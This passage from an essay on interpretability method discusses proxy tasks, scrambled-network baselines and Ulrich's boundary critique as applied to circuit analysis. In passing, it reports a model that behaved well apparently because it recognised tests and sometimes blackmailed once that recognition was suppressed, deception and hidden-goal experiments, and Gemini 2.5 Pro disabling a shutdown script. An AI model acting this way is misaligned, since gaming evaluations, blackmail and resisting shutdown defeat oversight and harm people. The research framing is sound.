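The essay's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers did not need a circuit or a full list of the model's features.

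The objection is that success at a task doesn't show that the mechanism is right. According to *Causality is Key*, a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet experiment, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone, while another direction did make it blackmail. So interventions that suppressed these remarks could differ in their other effects. The 8% might reflect how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real, or it might partly be a side effect of altering the model's activations. Google DeepMind describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty of this work.

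In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger, Yogesh, wants researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". Google DeepMind replies that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it. Another possible task is to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss more careful deception. The team therefore recommends that researchers keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal.

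This reply works when the researchers claim only what the task tested. Someone who finds a hidden goal by questioning the model has learned something important about the model, but not which circuit implements the goal. Researchers usually also want to draw conclusions about future models, and they can't test those conclusions directly. They then need some reason to expect the method to keep working, and knowledge of the mechanism could provide one. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a useful score also needs a comparison with scrambled networks.

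*Causality is Key* also allows the standard to vary with the task, so the two sides are closer than they seem. To sort inputs into two classes, a researcher can use any set of coordinates that keeps the classes apart. Steering a model may only require finding the region that a group of related concepts occupies, without separating those concepts from one another. Editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating it from the rest.

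For now, researchers can justify few findings by their practical benefit. A 2026 review by Orgad and colleagues, cited in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), found that few results in the field had led to concrete improvements in performance.

### What was feasible

According to the same paper, most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Often this is because, as Barez and colleagues explain, complex behaviours take much more time and computing to analyse. The relevant processes may be spread across the model and over a long response.

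Limited resources are a good reason to start small, but they don't show that what the researcher left out is unimportant. Google DeepMind is sceptical of studies of toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, where researchers can easily spend time on quirks that don't carry over to current systems. The team doesn't reject such projects but wants a stronger argument for why their results should matter elsewhere.

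A wider boundary can also require fewer resources. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Studying the activations of such a large model takes a lot of resources, so they read its written reasoning first. The reasoning suggested that the behaviour came from ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. Their explanation covers the prompt and the written reasoning but not how the network computes which instruction to follow, which they didn't need to know to fix the problem.

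### Stating what was left out

Systems thinkers have a method for examining boundary choices. In 1970, C. West Churchman argued that what an analysis includes or excludes is vital to its result, and he wanted analysts to keep bringing in more of the situation. Including everything is impossible, though. In the 1980s, Werner Ulrich developed boundary critique, in which analysts show how their claims depend on the boundary and how those claims would change if they drew it differently. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) presents it as a tool for reflective professional practice.

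Suppose a city judges a new road by how much time it saves drivers. Leaving out the people who live beside it makes the road look better. Including them adds noise and pollution to the relevant facts and raises the question of whether residents should help decide. *Stretching the Concept of Boundary* describes Ulrich's view that both the facts and the values in a claim can change with the boundary. Ulrich's method uses twelve questions about where to draw the boundary, and BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* explains that it deliberately gives people's perspectives equal standing, whatever their expertise.

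Ulrich (2022) holds that choosing the boundary for a practical decision is a question of legitimacy, not validity. This is only partly true of circuits, because researchers can test whether the omitted heads affect GPT-2's answers. But they can't determine by experiment whether the model's rare errors are worth explaining, or whether the people who live with those errors should have a say.

Applied to the indirect-object circuit, boundary critique would require a report of roughly this kind:

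- The researchers chose to explain why the model prefers one name to another in their own sentence templates, not why it produces a name at all or why it makes its rare errors.
- The units are attention heads at particular token positions, and the MLP blocks keep running unexplained.
- The researchers set the threshold for including backup heads themselves.
- Averages over three-name sentences replace the omitted heads' activity, and other baselines give different faithfulness scores.
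- The analysis stops at the logits.

Wang and colleagues disclosed most of these choices, though the comparison of baselines and much of the evidence about errors came later. *The Dead Salmons* also recommends that researchers report how much error remains in the best explanation they allowed, which rival explanations fit equally well, how much the result varies between runs, and how it compares with results from scrambled networks. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

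Researchers who justify their boundary can still choose one that favours the explanation they prefer. But readers can see the choice, and someone with a different purpose can repeat the study with another boundary.

The table lists tests that could undermine each reason, and what typically goes wrong when researchers rely on that reason alone.

| Reason for the boundary | Tests that bear on it | Typical failure |
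|---|---|---|
| The architecture supplies the parts | Repeat the analysis with smaller and larger units | The behaviour depends on a pattern spread over many parts |
| The circuit reproduces the behaviour | Change the baseline and prompts; search for rival circuits | The score takes a doubtful decision for granted, or a rival does equally well |
| The result is stable | Vary the shared assumptions; compare with scrambled networks and other tasks | Every repetition has the same flaw, or the same units appear for every task |
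| People can read the units | Predict the effect of changing a unit; compare with a partly random dictionary | A unit has a convincing name, but the model doesn't use it that way |
| The explanation is short | Try another measure of length; test new inputs | Another measure reverses the ranking, or the explanation leaves out something that matters |
| It helps with a practical task | Test under new conditions; compare with simpler methods and scrambled networks | The method relies on a quirk of the proxy task |
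| Nothing larger was feasible | Check a few larger cases; try cheap tests on the whole system | The cause lies in something the researcher left out |
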